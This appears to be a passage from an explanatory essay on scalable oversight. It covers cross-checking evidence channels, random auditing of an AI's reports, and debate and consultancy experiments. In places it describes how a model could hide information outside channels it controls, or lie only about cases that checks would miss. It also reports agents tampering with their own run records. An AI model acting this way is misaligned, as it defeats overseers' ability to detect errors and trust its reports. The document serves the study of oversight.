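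An overseer can learn more from several kinds of evidence by checking whether they agree. Mahran proves that, under this check, a model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what none of the other channels reveal, provided it can't influence them. A log that the model can't edit adds a channel, unlike an explanation the model gives in the same text. The overseer also needs to check that the model can't influence the other channels. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra agents tried to tamper with their own run records, though their reasoning remained transparent in these cases.

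### Checking what happened afterwards

An overseer can avoid the difference between tests and use by checking real reports. Suppose S makes 10,000 real reports and the overseer then investigates 500 of them, chosen at random after S has reported. If none proves false, the 3/n upper limit on the rate of false reports is 0.6%, which still allows 60 of the 10,000 to be false. S can't save its lies for unchecked cases, because nobody has chosen which cases to check when it reports, but it can still lie about flaws that the investigation would also miss.

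Waiting for incidents takes less effort than investigating, but it leaves a one-sided record, because flawed code that ships may eventually cause visible trouble and safe code that the overseer wrongly held back never will. Totals are easier to check than individual decisions. Fudenberg and Liang note that regulators of hiring and lending use approval rates for whole groups as a sign that a closer look is needed. But an overseer who checked only totals would not detect an S that reverses its reports in the original shipping decision, for the same reason that a quota would not stop it.

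The damage from false reports also depends on which code they concern, so limiting their number does not limit the damage. Sixty false reports on code with a loss of 3 each cause a total loss of 180, while a single one on code with a loss of 1,000 causes more than five times as much. The overseer should therefore investigate a larger share of reports where more is at stake, and investigate before shipping if the harm would be irreversible. For the most dangerous code, the overseer should investigate every report, which amounts to hiring a second reviewer.

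## Experiments in which people and weaker models consult stronger ones

An overseer who knows a source's error rates may still use its reports badly. Researchers study this by having a judge answer questions alone and then with advice from a stronger AI model. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can usually ask it questions. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Most experimenters assign each adviser an answer to defend, and in consultancy they assign the wrong one half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles everyday use of AI, because a user typically reviews one model's answer.

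Most of these experiments report only accuracy, the share of questions that judges get right. The gain in accuracy from an adviser measures the adviser's value to one kind of judge in one decision, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Accuracy is not enough for a Blackwell comparison, which depends on how often the judge reaches each conclusion in each state.

### Advice with evidence that judges can check

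*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Judges answered questions about stories that only the advisers could read. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With AI advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, partly because the AIs argued less convincingly for wrong answers.

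Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate had a clear advantage with AI advisers too. The advisers could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine. People were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Language models acting as judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions.

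The consultants defended the right answer exactly half the time, so their choice of answer carried no information. The 18-point gain must therefore have come from what they wrote, and the quotes probably account for much of it. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left only arguments, the accuracy of AI judges fell in both consultancy and debate. Accuracy was highest when advisers could send only quotes, which fits the theory of verifiable disclosure.

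Khan and colleagues also made advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and sending the one that another model preferred. This made AI judges more accurate when the advisers were debaters but less accurate when they were consultants, so a more able adviser can be a worse source when nobody argues against it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate consistently beat consultancy. It also made judges more accurate than they were alone when the advisers had an article that the judge hadn't read, except with the weakest judge. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters. Judges given the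 article themselves did best. Blackwell's theorem predicts this for a judge who updates correctly, since extracts from an article contain no more information about it than the article does.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges accepted its right and wrong choices about equally often. Such a verdict is a garbling of the consultant's choice, so an overseer who could see the choice directly would learn nothing more from the verdict. After debates, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

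### Judges who did worse with advice

Good's theorem rules out an average loss from free advice for a judge who updates correctly, but newer experiments have found losses.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19 with advice from GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser on 100 questions about little-known technologies and scientific developments. The judges were 507 people and eight language models. The table gives accuracy without and with advice, starting with the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

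| Judges and questions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, unseen stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language models, unseen stories | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, Covid-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, little-known technologies | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known technologies | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

Some participants lost more accuracy than the averages show. In the Covid-19 experiment, consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56%, while sceptics improved from 59% to 64%. Among the language models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48% after debates, but GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. People who saw debates about technologies started 10 points below those who saw consultants, so their 16-point gain probably overstates the advantage of debate. After the advice, the two groups were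 9 points apart.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, so neither was assigned a position to defend. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally. In three of five pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher than under consultancy, which has no critic, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, adding the critic had no effect.

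The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In one of the failed pairings, judges without a critic had worked through the problem themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts, compared with only 16% to 31% for judges with a critic. In Chen, Lin and Huang's model, a doctor who stopped investigating after receiving an AI's advice lost accuracy in much the same way. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't replace the critic. A single written critique did about as well as a full debate, so an overseer could skip the later rounds.

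The better format can also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative format, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. An overseer should therefore test formats on the judges who will use them before choosing one.

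### What a change of mind is worth

Rahman and colleagues give separate results for right and wrong consultants, and for judges who initially agreed or disagreed with them. These figures are enough to build an experiment in Blackwell's sense, where the state is whether the consultant was right and the report is the judge's pair of verdicts. The calculations below are new.

| Judge's verdicts before and after consultancy | Consultant right (218 sessions) | Consultant wrong (230 sessions) |
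|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the consultant both times | 56% | 32% |
| Changed sides | 35% | 38% |
| Disagreed both times | 10% | 30% |

A judge's change of mind was almost no evidence of whether the consultant was right. Of the 133 verdicts that moved to the consultant's side, only 62 (47%) moved to the right answer. Continued disagreement was much more informative, since the consultant was wrong in 69 of the 90 sessions where it occurred. An overseer who learned the judge's initial and final verdicts could treat a change of mind as "no opinion", like the middle report in QuantEcon's example.

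Before hearing the arguments, judges agreed with 62% of the consultants who were right and 39% of those who were wrong. Afterwards they agreed with 84% and 63%. Suppose consultants are equally likely to be right or wrong. If the judge agrees with the consultant before the arguments, the consultant has a 61% chance of being right, and if the judge disagrees, 38%. After the arguments, the chances are 57% and 30%. Neither range (38% to 61% before, 30% to 57% after) contains the other, so neither verdict dominates, and the early one is better for some decisions and the late one for others. With only 448 sessions, this result could be due to chance.

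The same figures suggest how judges would fare with more reliable consultants. If a consultant defends the right answer with probability r, and judges respond as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

0.84r + 0.37(1 − r).

With the consultant, judges would be more accurate than their unaided 61% if r is above about 0.52. They would be more accurate than someone who always follows the consultant, whose accuracy is r, only if r is below about 0.70. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, so their scrutiny would lower their accuracy. In practice, people who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably follow it more often.

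### Advisers who lie on instruction

In most of these experiments, an adviser defends a wrong answer because the experimenters told it to. The results show how convincingly it can argue for a falsehood, but not how often a model would deceive by choice, or about what. Khan and colleagues used models that training had inclined toward honesty, and these models often conceded when told to defend the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

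Assigning answers at random can make lies less harmful than they would be in real use. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. They suggest that this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. A misaligned source could get the same advantage deliberately by lying only about questions the judge can't check. On the other hand, few real sources are likely to lie half the time, as the assigned consultants do. The experiments don't measure the guarantee, because they don't test the judge against the worst strategy available to the source.

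### Better calibrated or better informed

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded people's full distributions of probabilities and compared them by Blackwell informativeness. They asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell was a *blast*, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI.

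The AI was right about 94% of the time. Each participant saw one of three versions of its predictions. One third of the participants saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another third saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them near 0 or 100%. The rest saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious version improved calibration. Hegeman and colleagues describe calibration with a straight line in log-odds:

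log-odds of the true frequency = slope × log-odds of the stated probability + constant.

A slope below 1 means people are too confident. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, the slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, while in the other groups it hardly changed. For that group, if we ignore the small constant, a stated probability of 95% corresponded to a true frequency of about 70% before and 83% afterwards. Participants classified just under 70% of cells correctly at first, and this share rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in every group.

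Hegeman and colleagues had to correct the stated probabilities before applying Blackwell's test. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one says 70% or 30% where the other says 99% or 1%. The second person's answers are more spread out, but both people provide the same information, and an overseer who knew their records would reach the same posteriors from either. Someone who compared only the stated numbers would therefore mistake confidence for knowledge. Hegeman and colleagues used the fitted line to estimate the correct posteriors from each participant's answers, then checked whether the later posteriors were a mean-preserving spread of the earlier ones.

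The later posteriors were barely more spread out, by about the same amount in all three groups. The AI's own posteriors were far more spread out than anyone's. So people who saw the cautious AI had learned to be less confident in general, but not which cells were hard to judge. An overseer who adopts these people's stated probabilities would gain a good deal from their time with the AI, but one who corrects those probabilities would gain almost nothing.

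This comparison is weaker evidence than the calibration result. Hegeman and colleagues hadn't planned it in advance. They pooled the participants and read the answer from graphs without a statistical test. Their final phase also measured what people had learned from an AI they no longer had, not the value of its advice while they had it.

### What AI advice adds to human judgment

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, separate what advice could add from what people actually get out of it. Let R(D) be the best expected payoff for someone who sees only a person's decisions D and interprets them correctly. Let R(D, V) be the best expected payoff for someone who also sees the AI's predictions V. The predictions then have a complementary value of

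R(D, V) − R(D).

Guo and colleagues estimate both terms from past cases by training a model to predict the state from the decisions alone and from the decisions and predictions together. If the payoffs are uncertain, they repeat the analysis over a family of payoff functions.

When they applied the method to detecting fake videos, they found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's unaided decisions contained about 15%, and the decisions of people who had seen the predictions contained about 30%. People who used the predictions optimally would have reached at least 65%, so more than half of the AI's value went unused. In a separate experiment, an AI with more complementary information improved people's decisions more, which agrees with the theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of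 an AI's signal alone, which benchmark scores reflect, from the value of that signal combined with what a person already knows.

Groups of models can also lose information when they vote or debate. According to *Multi-agent decision making*, the result is a garbling of everything the models know between them. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, multiplying the models' estimated probabilities for each answer gave better results than voting or debate. Multiplying the probabilities is exact only if the models' information is independent given the right answer. The experiments compare ways of combining sources, so they give an overseer little help in choosing which models to consult.

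*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates how people respond to AI advice without modelling how they think. In the experiment, people classified statements as true or false after seeing an AI's probability x that each statement was true. The paper estimates V(x), the share of correct classifications at each x. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than that, people would have been right more often by following the AI.

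This happened when the AI was confident, mainly because people trusted their own judgment too much, rather than the AI too little. Mistakes in combining their judgment with the AI's caused at least 7.7% of their wrong classifications. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little damage.

A better AI, in Blackwell's sense, produces a more spread-out distribution of x. Because the estimated V is convex, this never lowers people's average accuracy as long as V stays the same. So in this task, better information helped people who updated badly. Whitmeyer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it implies only that faulty updating must make better information harmful in some decision.

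Agarwal and colleagues used V to find the best division of work, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. Their accuracy predictions for five designs were within 1.6 percentage points of the results of a second experiment. Once the AI handled the confident cases, showing people its probability on the others added almost nothing. If people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability helped significantly, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as the exact number.

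The experiment used GPT-4o. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI classify everything. They assume that the AI's probabilities are calibrated, so their estimate excludes any benefit from a person catching an AI that misreports them.
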